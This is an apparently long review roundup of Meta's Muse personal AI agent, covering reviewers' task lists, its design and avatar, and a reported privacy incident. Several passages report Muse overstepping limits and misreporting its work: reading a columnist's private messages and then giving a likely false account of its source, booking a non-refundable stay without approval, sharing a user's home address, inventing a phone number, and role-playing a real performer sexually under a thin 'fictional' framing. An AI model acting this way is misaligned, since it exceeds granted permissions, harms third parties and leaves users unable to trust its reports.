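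The failed attempt to book a physical is arguably the worst result on the list, because the writer had already handed over details that an identity thief would want and still had to book the appointment some other way. When Muse fails at the start of a job, the user loses only a minute. Muse can sometimes pass identity checks, as it did when it phoned Tan's dental insurer.

Finally, the writer wanted a recurring cookie order timed to their menstrual cycle. This failed because period-tracking apps don't sync with Muse. Muse also added same-day delivery fees that the writer didn't want, but it caught the mistake itself before the order was canceled.

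### Two happier tests at Tom's Guide

Amanda Caswell had a much better experience using Muse for family chores, described in *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager for my family* (Tom's Guide, 4 October). Caswell has three children and has to keep track of soccer games, tournaments, and therapy and dentist appointments. The family's calendar used to be spread across Caswell's phone, the fridge, a chat with her husband, sticky notes in the office and her memory. Caswell writes that handing the administrative work to Muse has kept the household "more organized than ever".

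This result does not necessarily contradict the September test, in which Muse was close to useless with children's logistics, because the two writers needed different things from it. A family that forgets soccer games already has the information and needs it kept in one place. The September writer wanted Muse to deal with a school, a trampoline park and the Girl Scouts, so the result depended on systems that neither Muse nor the writer controlled.

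Some of Caswell's improvement might also have come without Muse. Anyone who combines five scattered calendars will probably miss fewer appointments, and a free shared calendar can combine them too. To separate the two effects, Caswell would need to use only a shared calendar for a month and compare the rate of missed appointments with the rate under Muse.

Elton Jones had Muse automate ten tasks and was impressed. The headline of the Tom's Guide review, *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*, published on 7 October, also expresses disbelief at how well Muse "handled everything". Jones already used ChatGPT and another AI app, Genspark, and decided that Muse was worth keeping on the phone alongside them.

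If "everything" is meant literally, Muse scored ten out of ten. However, reminders and trip alerts are fairly easy tasks for an agent. Muse only has to wait for a certain time, or watch for a change, and then message its own user. It doesn't need to pay anyone or pass an identity check. Failures are also easy to miss, because a user who gets no alert may assume that nothing about the trip has changed. Jones could have checked for missed alerts by looking up each flight or booking by hand for a few days.

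### Simple, hard and weird jobs

Mikah Sargent, who presents TWiT's *Hands-On AI*, tested Muse on two simple jobs, two hard ones and two weird ones. The written version TWiT published on 15 October is labelled "AI-generated, human-reviewed", so small details such as prices may differ from the episode.

Before starting, Sargent checked Muse's settings to see how often it would ask for permission and which services it could access. He also keeps the setting that lets Meta train its models on his interactions turned off.

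For the first simple job, Sargent asked Muse for the three biggest AI stories of the week every Thursday at 9 a.m., one line each, with links. Muse confirmed the schedule and added the job to its list. He then asked for three well-reviewed ramen restaurants nearby that were open after 9 p.m. on Fridays, in a table with prices and links. Muse found places that closed at 10 p.m., 11 p.m. and midnight. It included a gluten-free option without being asked, because it remembered that Sargent needs one.

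The harder planning job was a Saturday day trip for two, within two hours' drive and under $200 including gas, food and tickets. Muse had to check that every stop would be open. It compared the weather in different places and chose the Columbia River Gorge, in the Pacific Northwest, because the alternatives looked rainier. The plan included scenic stops, a fish hatchery, a farm and a lunch with gluten-free options, and came to about $130. Muse delivered it as a PDF with photos, which Sargent could share.

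Sargent also asked for a web page to count the glasses of water he drank each day, with one big button for adding a glass. Muse passed the work to a helper agent and returned a working page a couple of minutes later. The page had extras he hadn't asked for, including a button to undo a mistaken tap, an adjustable daily goal and a seven-day chart. The count was still there after he left the page and came back.

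The weird jobs were mostly for fun. Muse took the name Captain Toast, talked like a 1940s radio announcer, and made a picture of itself at its radio desk when Sargent asked for one. It also wrote and generated a podcast in which two hosts argued about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. He found it entertaining but didn't expect it to replace him yet.

TWiT reports no corrections in any of the six jobs, partly because Sargent's requests were unusually clear. He specified how many restaurants he wanted, on which day and until what hour, and the format of the answer. Most people would make a vaguer request, such as "somewhere good for ramen", and then have to explain what they meant.

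Water trackers are also easy to check, since Sargent could press the button and see whether the number went up. The restaurants' opening hours could be wrong without anyone noticing until they arrived and found the place closed, and TWiT advises readers to look them up elsewhere. The same applies to the stops on the day trip and the estimated cost.

Sargent would use Muse for code, websites, small tools and research, but for now he would rather buy things and talk to people himself. None of the six jobs on his list involved a purchase or a message to another person, so the perfect score is good evidence that Muse can do the work he already trusts it with, but very little evidence of how well it would handle purchases or messages.

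### One job with a target in dollars

Eric Hal Schwartz tested whether Muse could find him $1,000 in savings, which Meta's Alexandr Wang had encouraged people to try as part of the "#MuseMoneyChallenge". His TechRadar article, *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000* (24 September), reports that he saved $35.

Other people had posted about finding cheaper insurance, forgotten subscriptions and unused gift cards. Many of the early examples came from Meta's own employees. Even without the employees' posts, a hashtag would overstate the typical savings, because someone who saves $1,000 has much more reason to post than someone who saves $35.

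Muse reached 3.5% of the target, but there may have been little to find. Schwartz may waste less money than most people and have no forgotten subscriptions. To judge Muse's skill, a tester would need to know how much there was to find, for example by having an accountant go through the same statements. Schwartz still thought the results showed how impressive Muse can be for someone willing to let it into their life.

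Savings toward a dollar target can also be counted in different ways. If Muse finds an unused subscription that costs $10 a month, cancelling it saves $10 over a month or $120 over a year, so two people with the same bank statements could report very different results.

### Results by task

The table includes PYMNTS's launch-week test, which had only three errands: buying toilet paper from Amazon, ordering a pizza from Domino's, and booking a restaurant through Resy.

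| Task | Reviewer | Outcome | Cause of failure, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an inbox into a daily digest | The News International | Done | |
| Find unused subscriptions | The News International | Found one | |
| Organize a trampoline park party | The News International | Failed | Needed human judgement |
| Complete a school signup form | The News International | Failed | Google login |
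| Follow a Girl Scouts discussion | The News International | Failed | No access to the WhatsApp chat |
| Renew a Girl Scouts membership | The News International | Failed | Payment page timed out |
| Review resting heart rate | The News International | Done, with unremarkable advice | |
| Book an annual physical | The News International | Failed | Insurance verification |
| Order cookies to match a menstrual cycle | The News International | Failed | Period-tracking apps don't sync |
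| Reorder toilet paper on Amazon | PYMNTS | Failed | Transaction didn't complete |
| Order a Domino's pizza | PYMNTS | Failed | Transaction didn't complete |
| Reserve a table on Resy | PYMNTS | Failed | Transaction didn't complete |
| Schedule a weekly news brief | TWiT | Scheduled | |
| Find late-opening ramen restaurants | TWiT | Done | |
| Plan a day trip for under $200 | TWiT | Done, at about $130 | |
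| Build a water tracker | TWiT | Done | |
| Take on a new personality | TWiT | Done | |
| Make a two-minute podcast | TWiT | Done | |
| Find $1,000 in savings | TechRadar | Found $35 | |
| Run a household of five | Caswell, Tom's Guide | "More organized than ever" | |
| Automate ten tasks | Jones, Tom's Guide | All went well | |

The 18 jobs counted at the start come from The News International, PYMNTS and TWiT. Eight of them needed another organization to accept a booking, a signup or an order, and Muse completed none of those. Of the other ten, it failed only at following the WhatsApp discussion.

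Muse can get through some checkouts, as it did with Tan's groceries. But grocery shops make ordering easy because they want new customers. Schools and doctors' offices have less reason to simplify their forms, which are often awkward even for people.

### Whether the model, the website or the request was at fault

By the reviewers' accounts, a website or a missing Connection caused eight of the nine failures. PYMNTS drew the same conclusion about its three errands, blaming the setup and checkout rather than the AI's reasoning. Amazon's block began after both tests, so it didn't cause any of the failures, but Resy's opposition to automated agents may have affected the restaurant booking.

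This probably understates the model's part in the failures. Most people reload a payment page when it times out. A human assistant asked by a parent to follow a chat they couldn't see would ask for a copy of the discussion. To time the cookies, they would need only the date of the last period and the usual length of the cycle. Muse can already run jobs on a schedule, so getting those two facts from the writer mattered more than having an app. If it never asked for them, the model planned badly, even though the missing Connection was a real obstacle.

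But there is a limit to how resourceful an agent should be. It can harmlessly reload a page, but it shouldn't guess the answer to an insurance company's question or look for a way around a school's login, as an intruder would. Muse was right to stop if the alternative was guessing, though it could have stopped sooner. Ideally, it would find out what an insurance check requires before collecting part of someone's Social Security number.

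The birthday party is the only failure that seems to come from the request itself. Muse can't find out from an inbox which children to invite, how much to spend or what to do about a child who dislikes trampolines, so it would have to ask the parent many questions. It might have done better with a smaller task, such as comparing the prices of three parks for 12 children on a particular Saturday. Clearer instructions also fixed Radochia's eBay searches.

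The model made few plain errors in these tests. One was the unwanted delivery fees, which Muse caught. TWiT mentions a worse error from another early review, in which Muse made up a restaurant's phone number and later said it had done so. Because Muse can place calls, a false number could lead it to give a stranger the user's personal details.

Such errors are probably more common than the table suggests, because it lists the daily digest as a success even though nobody checked what Muse left out. Nobody checked for omissions when Muse handled Ulanoff's and Radochia's inboxes either.

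### How much help Muse needed

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as help, since a routine approval request doesn't mean that Muse got stuck. According to Axios, users can limit a permission to a task, service, transaction or period of time. Someone who grants permissions one transaction at a time will get far more interruptions than someone who grants them for a month, even if Muse works equally well for both.

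For this reason, the number of times Muse asks for something is a poor measure of its ability. Corrections are more informative, because they show that Muse misunderstood the job or got it wrong. The reviewers describe no case among the 18 jobs in which Muse succeeded after being corrected. It either got the job right without help or didn't finish. This suggests that the testers mostly gave each job one try, whereas Gizmodo's adventure game took several attempts.

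PYMNTS counted setup as help from the user, and compared Muse to an intern who needs detailed instructions, access to accounts and "supervision at every step". But Sargent found he had to explain less after using Muse for longer. He didn't have to mention gluten when he asked for ramen or a day trip, because Muse already had that information.

### What a list of tasks can prove

Lists are better evidence than impressions because readers can use them to reach their own verdict. A reader without children can ignore four of the September test's six failures, which leaves three successes in five tasks. Someone who mostly wants restaurant tips and small web pages will learn more from Sargent. Readers can't break down Tan's overall verdict this way.

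A set list also makes it harder to leave out failures. After two pleasant weeks with Muse, a reviewer without a list may forget a form it couldn't submit. If the reviewer has promised to report on ten tasks, readers will notice if one is missing.

But the score depends heavily on who writes the list. The September writer picked messy personal chores to see whether Muse could reduce the work, and it scored three out of nine. Sargent picked tasks to show a general audience how an agent differs from a chatbot, and it scored six out of six. The two reviewers would probably have reached each other's verdicts if they had used each other's lists.

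Nine jobs are very few, even as a measure of one person's chores. If they were a random sample of everything the September writer needed done, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Repeating the jobs would help, particularly the ones that depend on other people's websites. It could show whether the writer had bad luck with a membership page that times out once in 20 visits, or whether the page always times out for Muse's browser, in which case parents shouldn't rely on Muse for that renewal.

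The reviewers also share no definition of success. Sargent's weekly brief counts as done because Muse scheduled it, but a stricter tester would wait until Thursday and read the stories. The heart rate job counts because Muse gave sensible advice, though the writer learned almost nothing from it. If both counted as failures, Muse's total would fall from nine to seven out of 18. A tester could avoid this problem by writing down what the finished job should look like before Muse starts. For the school form, that would be a confirmation email from the school.

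## Reviews of the product's design

Meta presented Muse as the first personal AI agent "Built for Everyone". Several reviewers considered whether people with no technical background would find it easy to understand and pleasant to use. Most thought they would, though the reviewers disagreed about Muse's furry avatar. Their reviews help explain why so many people tried Muse, but contain few results showing whether it did its work correctly.

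### Siegler's case for the product

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology column Spyglass, had mocked Meta's AI efforts for months. Eight days after Muse launched, he called it "pretty great" in *Meta's Amusing Muse* (Siegler, 2026). It was perhaps the first Meta product he had really liked using since Paper, a reading app that Facebook shut down in 2016.

The praise was mainly for the agent. Siegler thought the Muse Spark models seemed good too, but many companies now have good models. Personal assistants have been much harder to get right, and Siegler described the category as "filled with carcasses".

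Siegler praised three parts of the app, the first of which was the avatar. Microsoft had already tried a cute cloud-like blob for its Copilot assistant, and OpenAI's Codex has "pets". Siegler thinks a character suits Muse better because it represents one lasting assistant, and the user gives that assistant jobs and then discusses them with it. Siegler named it Moneypenny, after the secretary in the James Bond stories. The avatar also shows when Muse is thinking or working, which is useful because a job can take minutes and the user might otherwise assume Muse had stalled.

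The Ideas tab suggests things to ask Muse for. Siegler sees it as an answer to the "blank page" and "boil the ocean" problems, where a new user struggles to think of a first request because the text box is empty and the software can attempt almost anything. Radochia recommended Muse as the first stop for people new to AI, partly because of this tab. As far as Siegler could tell, Meta keeps updating the suggestions, combining general ideas with what the user has discussed with Muse and which services they have connected.

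Siegler considers these Connections the key feature because they can give Muse information about its user from the start, which a new assistant normally lacks. Facebook, Instagram and Threads take one tap to add because the user already has a Meta login. On an iPhone, Muse can also bring in the calendar, contacts, reminders, and health and home data, but not Apple's Messages. Google's services and Outlook only need the user's authorization.

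If the Ideas tab draws on Connections, someone who connects only a calendar will presumably get duller suggestions than someone who connects everything. Cautious users would then be judging Muse by its duller suggestions when they decide whether to trust it with their email.

### Why OpenClaw stayed with enthusiasts

Siegler expected some readers to object that OpenClaw could already do all this. OpenClaw is open-source and runs on the user's own machine with whichever AI model the user chooses. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*, which uses one of OpenClaw's earlier names, reports that Federico Viticci of the website MacStories sent it voice notes through Telegram and used it to replace automations he had been paying Zapier to run. He thought it could probably build anything he could imagine, but still called it "a boutique, nerdy project".

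Siegler liked some of the ideas in OpenClaw too, but saw no way regular users would buy a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and set it up as a server. Muse gives each user a ready-made computer in Meta's cloud. Azhar (2026), who has an OpenClaw agent as an "AI chief of staff", still accepted much of this in *Your agent, whose interests?*, and found Muse's character cuter and Muse itself "probably easier to use".

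Running everything in Meta's cloud makes Muse easy to use but takes away some of the user's control. OpenClaw users can choose the model and keep the agent's files at home, although a model in another company's cloud will still receive whatever the agent sends it. Muse users have to rely on Meta for all of this. However, an agent with its own computer is less likely to damage files on its owner's laptop, though it could still mess up an inbox.

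Muse is so similar to OpenClaw that Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, called it a "re-skinned version of OpenClaw". Dellinger also wrote that Meta had acquired OpenClaw earlier in the year, but this appears to be wrong. According to Siegler, OpenClaw's founder apparently turned down an offer from Mark Zuckerberg and joined OpenAI.

### A family brief and some shopping

Lenny's Newsletter published "Muse review: The personal AI agent that gets consumer UX right" (UX means user experience) on the same day as Siegler's column. According to ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026), the newsletter tested setup, calendar management, personal goals, a morning newsletter for the family, shopping in the browser, and the animated avatar. ClawBeat uses AI to summarize articles about agents, so its accounts of the results are second-hand and may contain mistakes.

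At least one of its statements about shopping must be wrong. That first summary says Muse handles e-commerce "seamlessly", but ClawBeat's *How I AI* (2026), which summarizes the newsletter's second article five days later, reports that Muse struggled with shopping in the browser. The second account is more believable because it reports a specific weakness in a review that otherwise praises Muse, while the first seems to rest on an assumption that everything on the list worked. The second account also fits the results from the fixed task lists.

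Some of the evidence on shopping is positive. ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a summary of Wired's review, reports that Muse could modify complex orders on shopping sites and was good at finding local deals on Facebook Marketplace. Changing an order may be easier than placing one, since the shop often already has the customer's address and card details.

The newsletter's reviewer, whom ClawBeat calls only Claire, was happier with how Muse asked for permission. It requested access only when a job needed it, confirmed what it had found, and asked for approval before acting on personal data. It also used simple language. For someone new to agents, requests made as needed are probably better than a long page of permissions on the first day, because the purpose of each request is clear.

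Wired's reviewer disliked the constant prompts for more personal information. The two reviewers may have been describing much the same behavior, since a request during a job seems considerate the first few times but may feel like nagging by the 20th. Because Muse asks little by little, users never have to decide about the whole list of requests at once, and some would refuse if they did. Users can edit Muse's memory but can't switch it off completely.

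Claire's best result was the morning brief. With little prompting, Muse produced a well-structured PDF for the family and pointed out scheduling conflicts. The conflicts are good evidence that Muse did more than format the information, because a parent can check them against the calendar. The layout is much weaker evidence, since a brief that leaves out a dentist appointment will look just as polished as a complete one. People may also be less inclined to double-check a polished brief than a messy list.

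Muse also tracked Claire's personal goals, and ClawBeat recommends its approach to researchers. Meta advertises that Muse turns long-term goals into action plans, but nobody could tell eight days after the launch whether these plans work. A runner, for example, would need months to find out whether Muse's training plan for a half marathon was any good.

Claire was also impressed by the audit trail, which logged the tools Muse used, the scripts it ran and the steps it took. A programmer could use the log to find where a job went wrong, but Muse is meant for people who don't want to learn about scripts, so many users will probably get little from it. The log is also a limited check on accuracy, since it may show that Muse opened a restaurant's page but not whether it read the opening hours correctly.

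### The furry avatar

Meta's mascot for Muse is a small furry creature called Jolly. ClawBeat describes the animated avatar working on a tiny laptop during tasks and using an orb when it creates media, so the user can see what kind of task it is doing. Critics object to how cute it is.

On the design site Creative Bloq, Fear (2026) criticised the avatar in *Meta's new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised*, which has a second headline calling the avatar "a distraction from the bigger picture". Wired made a similar complaint in *Meta's Muse Is Adults-Only. Why Does It Look Like a Kids' Toy?* (2026), an article listed under ClawBeat.

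Some designers defend mascots, including Kevin Walker, chief creative officer at the design company Buck. In *AI needs mascots and only humans can make them*, he presents Muse's character and its rivals as a way to make AI friendlier and easier to interact with, and connects them to the human instinct to find faces in everything. Given his job, he is partly arguing for the work that designers do.

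Whether a cartoon feels childish is mostly a matter of taste, and users can change how theirs looks. One user made Cilantro, a green furry creature with glasses. Jessica Hische made "Mister Business", three fluffy creatures in a trench coat. These users seem to be enjoying themselves, and their taste is no worse a guide than Fear's.

The second headline raises a more serious worry, that a cute character makes people less careful. Dellinger accuses Meta of trying to "chibi-wash" its image (chibi is a Japanese style of drawing small, cute figures). In *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, Bode (2026) jokes that mass surveillance "has never been more adorable".

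If the critics are right, people who meet Jolly should connect more accounts than people who see a plain icon. Meta could test this by showing each version to half of its new users and comparing how many give Muse access to their email or bank accounts. If Jolly raised that number, the critics would have a good point, because Jolly's furry face doesn't make Muse any safer.

Jonathan Bell of Wallpaper was still unconvinced after a couple of weeks with what he called a "virtual furball". Bell thinks Muse's chatty, personable manner disguises a more complicated process. Other companies have given conversational AI a character, but Bell considers the stakes higher because the company is Meta. He also sees the app as a preview of the Muse Charm, a pocket-sized device that Zuckerberg showed in September and that will feature a personalized Jolly. Bell suspects that such devices matter to Meta mainly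 as a steady source of revenue.

Bell's complaint about Muse's deference is also a criticism of its character. Siegler finds it natural to give jobs to something that feels like an assistant. But people value human assistants partly because they object to bad plans, such as a 40-minute connection at a large airport. A character that agrees with everything may be pleasant to use but let its user book a connection they are likely to miss.

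### Whether design was the real advance

In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, Mete Polat (2026), a product designer who has worked at companies such as Netflix and Peloton, argues that Muse has no fundamentally new abilities. For more than a year, other agents had been able to use a browser, run scheduled jobs and take orders from a phone. Anyone willing to tinker could have done the same things six months earlier.

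Polat thinks Meta succeeded by removing choices. Polat uses ChatGPT and complains that starting or continuing a chat there takes ten decisions, including whether to use ChatGPT or Codex, whether to work locally or in the cloud, and which project to open. Muse has one main chat and no menu of models. Users can also immediately grasp the idea of a personal helper with a computer. Polat considers the avatar customization "gimmicky and unnecessary", but acknowledges that most people probably feel differently. Polat also thinks the Feed in the ideas area is redundant.

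The idea of a software assistant is much older than Muse. Azhar quotes the researcher Pattie Maes, who in 1994 described software agents as a "personal assistant" that learns from its user. The long gap between the idea and the product suggests that Siegler and Polat may give the models too little credit. When an app no longer asks the user to make a choice, the software has to make it. A single chat for everything would have worked poorly with a model that often chose the wrong tool, so better models probably made the simple design possible.

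Radochia's November test supports Polat's view that Muse has no new abilities, since OpenAI's much more expensive Dot did the same jobs just as well. Polat attributes Muse's rise partly to product marketing and to Meta's advertising business, which can pay for a generous free allowance for as long as it takes to win people over.

We can't tell from Muse's download figures how much of its success was due to design. It had more than 900,000 downloads in its first week, according to ClawBeat's summary of Wired's review, and soon became the top free iPhone app in the US. But Meta promoted it on Instagram and WhatsApp, an advantage that few rivals could match, and the other agents had handicaps unrelated to design. OpenClaw needed a machine to run on, and Instinct, an assistant that people text, was invitation-only. It would be more informative if OpenAI made Dots free for a few months and most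 people still preferred Muse.

Download counts also don't show whether Meta can "keep people using it", the question in Siegler's subtitle. The 10 million people who had set up Muse by October include anyone who tried it for an evening and never came back. Dellinger suspects that Meta would be content with such users, because they may forget to withdraw the permissions they gave. Radochia was still using Muse in November, but one technology writer's experience is weak evidence. A better measure would be what share of the people who set up Muse in September were still giving it jobs three months later.

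Good design can make an agent somewhat more reliable by helping people give clearer instructions or notice an approval request. But someone can easily ask Muse to book an annual physical and still end up without an appointment, as the September tester did. Ease of use can even increase the number of mistakes, because people may give Muse more jobs while it gets the same proportion wrong.

To measure what the design adds, a tester could recruit 40 people with no technical background and give half of them Muse and the other half OpenClaw, already set up and running a similarly capable model. The tester would give everyone the same ten errands, then count how many each group finished correctly and how many mistakes its members noticed. If the results were about equal, Muse's design would deserve credit for getting people to start using an agent, but not for making the agent better at completing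 tasks.

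## The reported reading of a writer's private messages

Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., made the most serious complaint by a reviewer in September. He reported that Muse had used private texts from Apple's Messages app without his permission and had then given a false account of how it got them. Meta said Muse can't read Messages unless the user allows it. Muse probably read the texts, and some setting on Aten's Mac probably let it, but he doesn't seem to have known he had agreed to this.

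### What Aten reported

Aten was messaging Stephen Robles, his co-host on the podcast *Primary Technology*, about the new iPhones. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that he turn the conversation into a column. Muse also offered to do the research and pointed out that his editor expected a column by Monday.

TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes Aten as writing "I never gave it permission to read my messages". The Verge's reviewer had also been uneasy about how much Muse knew, but Aten's complaint is more specific because he remembered deliberately refusing Muse access to his messages.

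But when Aten checked Muse's settings afterwards, the connection to Messages was on. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, takes this detail from Aten's second column on the subject, in which Aten complained that Meta's explanations missed the point. Heer still found the story confusing because Aten didn't clearly describe the circumstances, particularly which permissions he had given Muse on his Mac.

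Muse's first explanation was that it had read Aten's notifications. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) thinks Muse clearly made this up, but he admits in *Muse privacy and trust* that it is very hard to work out afterwards exactly what went wrong.

Muse is unlikely to have guessed what Aten was discussing. A new iPhone and a Monday deadline are easy to guess about a technology columnist, but Muse's message matched both and arrived moments after the conversation. A guess is still conceivable because Muse sometimes invents private information. In November, it sent two bank balances to a Meta employee who used it for fishing weather and had never discussed banking with it.

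### How a text can reach Muse

The Muse Secure VM offers little protection here because Muse also has a Mac app, which runs on the user's own computer. Unlike the iPhone app, it has a connector for Messages.

The most direct way for an app to read a user's texts is to open the file where Messages stores them. macOS lets other apps open this file only if the user has granted them Full Disk Access, which covers nearly everything on the computer. According to Heer, Andy Stone of Meta said that Muse needs both Full Disk Access and the Messages connector.

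Reece tested the first of these conditions by adding code to the Mac app for Micro.blog. The app tried to open the Messages file and failed. It then tried through Terminal, another Mac program that might already have Full Disk Access. macOS displayed a permission request, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed.

When a text arrives, the device often shows the sender's name and some of the message in a notification, so an app that can read notifications can also get that text without opening Messages. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the recipient's phone has to decrypt a message before displaying it.

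Muse can also read the screen. Reuters showed this in November, after a Meta employee posted that Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She called it "an extreme privacy violation" and didn't recall giving Muse access to other apps.

Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reports that Reuters repeated this access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools. Both times it bypassed Meta's Connector tool and relied on permissions from the initial setup. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, reports that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

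These results weaken Meta's defense. Stone's two conditions and Reece's test concern the Messages file, so they don't rule out Muse reading the screen. If Aten had the chat with Robles open on his Mac, Muse might have read it there without Full Disk Access or the connector. A screenshot can also capture a notification, so even Muse's own explanation may have been partly right. However, the testers told Muse to read the messages and Aten didn't, so the tests showed only that Muse can read messages from the screen.

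### Whether the Mac allowed it

Aten's Mac almost certainly gave Muse technical permission to read the texts. macOS normally protects the Messages file and the screen until the user changes a setting, and nobody has shown that Muse bypassed that protection.

Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, quotes a harsher view from Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer who called Aten "noisy" and "confused". Johnson thinks Aten granted Full Disk Access but won't admit it, even to himself.

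Johnson gave no evidence about Aten's Mac, but the way macOS handles this permission makes the accusation plausible. Tsai explains that macOS has no standard pop-up for it. The user has to go deep into System Settings and add the app to a list, which takes more than one careless tap. But someone could follow an app's setup instructions without much thought and not remember it two weeks later.

It is harder to explain why the Messages connector was on. Aten may have misremembered refusing it, or Muse may have switched it on by mistake, perhaps when he granted some other permission. If Muse switched it on, Meta's argument that users control their Connections would be much weaker.

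### Whether Aten knew what he had allowed

Aten may well have given Muse permission without giving informed consent, which also requires understanding what a permission setting would let the app do.

The names of the Mac permissions don't make clear what an app can read. "Full Disk Access" sounds like it covers documents, and many people don't think of their texts as files on a disk. The permission is also all or nothing. Tsai's spam filter needs it to read the user's mail, but it also exposes their texts and browsing history. Accessibility tools can be just as misleading, because a user who turns them on so that Muse can click buttons may not expect it to read a private chat.

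On Android, permission to read notifications is easy to confuse with the much more common permission to send them. One Meta employee found that Muse could read notifications by default. Meta's spokesperson replied that users must opt in, according to Ma (2026) in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*. Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's staff and the public use different versions of Muse. But if Meta employees were surprised by what Muse could read, most other users probably would be too.

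Meta also pointed out that Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm this in a settings screen. The second step makes accidental approval less likely, but users who agree twice may still not know that Muse could bring up a private conversation unprompted. Some may not even read the requests. Techlicious cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those prompts may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, though Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue".

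Users can also agree to a task without realizing what Muse will do to complete it. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* describes a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a bad price and gave the buyer the man's home address. The buyer drove half an hour to pick up the keyboard but left without it because Muse never notified the man that the buyer had arrived.

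Even if Aten had fully understood the settings, he couldn't have consented for Robles or his editor. Other agents raise the same problem. In August, ChatGPT gained a plugin that can search old texts and summarize group chats on a Mac. Fortune (2026) reported that the person installing it has to approve the access, but the other people in the chats do not.

### What Meta and Apple did next

Paul's article drew on more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. In one, according to Constantin, an employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If that is accurate, the rule that purchases always need an approval request did not hold in the version that employee had.

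Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the Reuters examples "isolated incidents". He said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant, and that many of the strange messages were hallucinations Meta had already dealt with. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team had told colleagues that Muse has built-in prompts to engage users between sessions and seemed to be inventing messages in response. Such prompts could also explain why Muse contacted Aten without being asked, but not how it knew what he was discussing.

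Even if Muse stopped inventing messages, it could still read real ones. Reuters' tests indicated that it could still access Signal in November. Meta's terms of service also make users responsible for what Muse does, which is a lot to ask of people who may not know what they have allowed it to do.

On 2 October, Apple said some developers were using Full Disk Access to expose people's data without their "full knowledge and understanding". It promised to require "very explicit user action" before an app could get this access, and noted that communication apps can also expose the data of the people users communicate with. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, noted that Apple didn't name the developers, but Heer thought it was clearly responding to Aten's claim.

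In November, Apple made changes in a test version of macOS 27.3. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) reports that this version splits one broad setting into two to make clearer what the user is allowing. Pandey's *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (2026) reports that it also has app-by-app permissions and stronger warnings before the user grants Full Disk Access. Clearer warnings should help people in Aten's position, but not Robles, who never sees them.

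### Whether Muse lied

TechRadar wrote that Muse "lied" when Aten questioned it. Lying means saying something you know is false, but an AI model can produce a plausible explanation without checking whether it is true, and notifications were a plausible guess.

How bad this is depends on what information the model had. If the Mac app passed it the text without labeling its source, the model couldn't have identified the source without checking a log, and should have reported that. But if the model had itself requested a screenshot a few steps earlier, and that step was still in the conversation, it had the right answer available and gave a different one. That would be more troubling, but wouldn't prove an intention to deceive.

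In either case, users shouldn't rely on Muse's own account of what it did. It could also report reading something it never opened.

The audit trail would be better evidence, provided it is complete. The entries from just before the notification could show whether Muse opened the Messages file, took a screenshot or read a notification, and therefore whether its explanation was false. They might also show when the Messages connector was turned on, but not what Aten understood when he set up the app. Tsai complains that macOS doesn't show users what an app did with Full Disk Access, so they can't check the trail against it.

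### How other outlets retold the story

Futurism covered the case on 22 September under a headline suggesting that Muse might be the creepiest AI agent ever released. ClawBeat's *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the article, reports that Muse seemingly got the texts by monitoring notifications. This matches the explanation Muse gave Aten, so it doesn't independently confirm how Muse got them.

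Futurism's article included a reply from David Singleton, a Meta vice president, who tried to clarify how the scanning of notifications worked. ClawBeat doesn't give his explanation. His reply is hard to reconcile with Stone's later account of Full Disk Access and the connector if he accepted that Muse had scanned Aten's notifications, but consistent with it if he denied that.

TechRadar published an article a day later, quoting Aten at length. Its headline presents it as fact that the messages were read without permission, and as the reason the TechRadar writer wasn't ready to trust AI agents. The article is a useful record of Aten's claims, but it doesn't appear to add evidence for them.

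The claims had grown by 28 September. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) alleged that Muse took past as well as present messages and uploaded them to Meta's cloud, even against explicit instructions. If Muse did collect old messages, it probably used the Messages file, because a screenshot captures only what is on the screen. Two days later, Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote more cautiously that Muse had "reportedly" read the messages.

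These headlines, which appeared within about a week, were all about Aten, though someone who saw them might think that several people had caught Muse reading their texts. The Reuters tests support his complaint much more strongly than the headlines do, because other people used other devices and could watch Muse get the messages.

### A performer's test of role-play

Another user, the adult performer Vanniall, found a different kind of failure by deliberately testing Muse's limits. She had heard from fans who used chatbots to practice talking to her. In *'No One Is Like This'*, a 404 Media article from 12 November, Cole (2026) describes how Vanniall posed as a fan preparing to meet her at a convention and asked Muse to play her.

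Muse agreed to a friendly meeting, but refused when Vanniall told it that the character shouldn't say no to anything. It sensibly objected that her professional work didn't show what she would consent to in private. But it then created a "fictional" version of her that was identical to the real one, took part in sexual role-play as that character, and encouraged the kind of behavior that Vanniall had recently had to fend off from a real fan.

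Meta lets Muse have sexual conversations with adults. Vanniall and other performers had already criticized this in Wired in October, because Meta penalizes them for much milder content. Vanniall's test revealed the narrower problem that Muse would imitate a real person without their consent.

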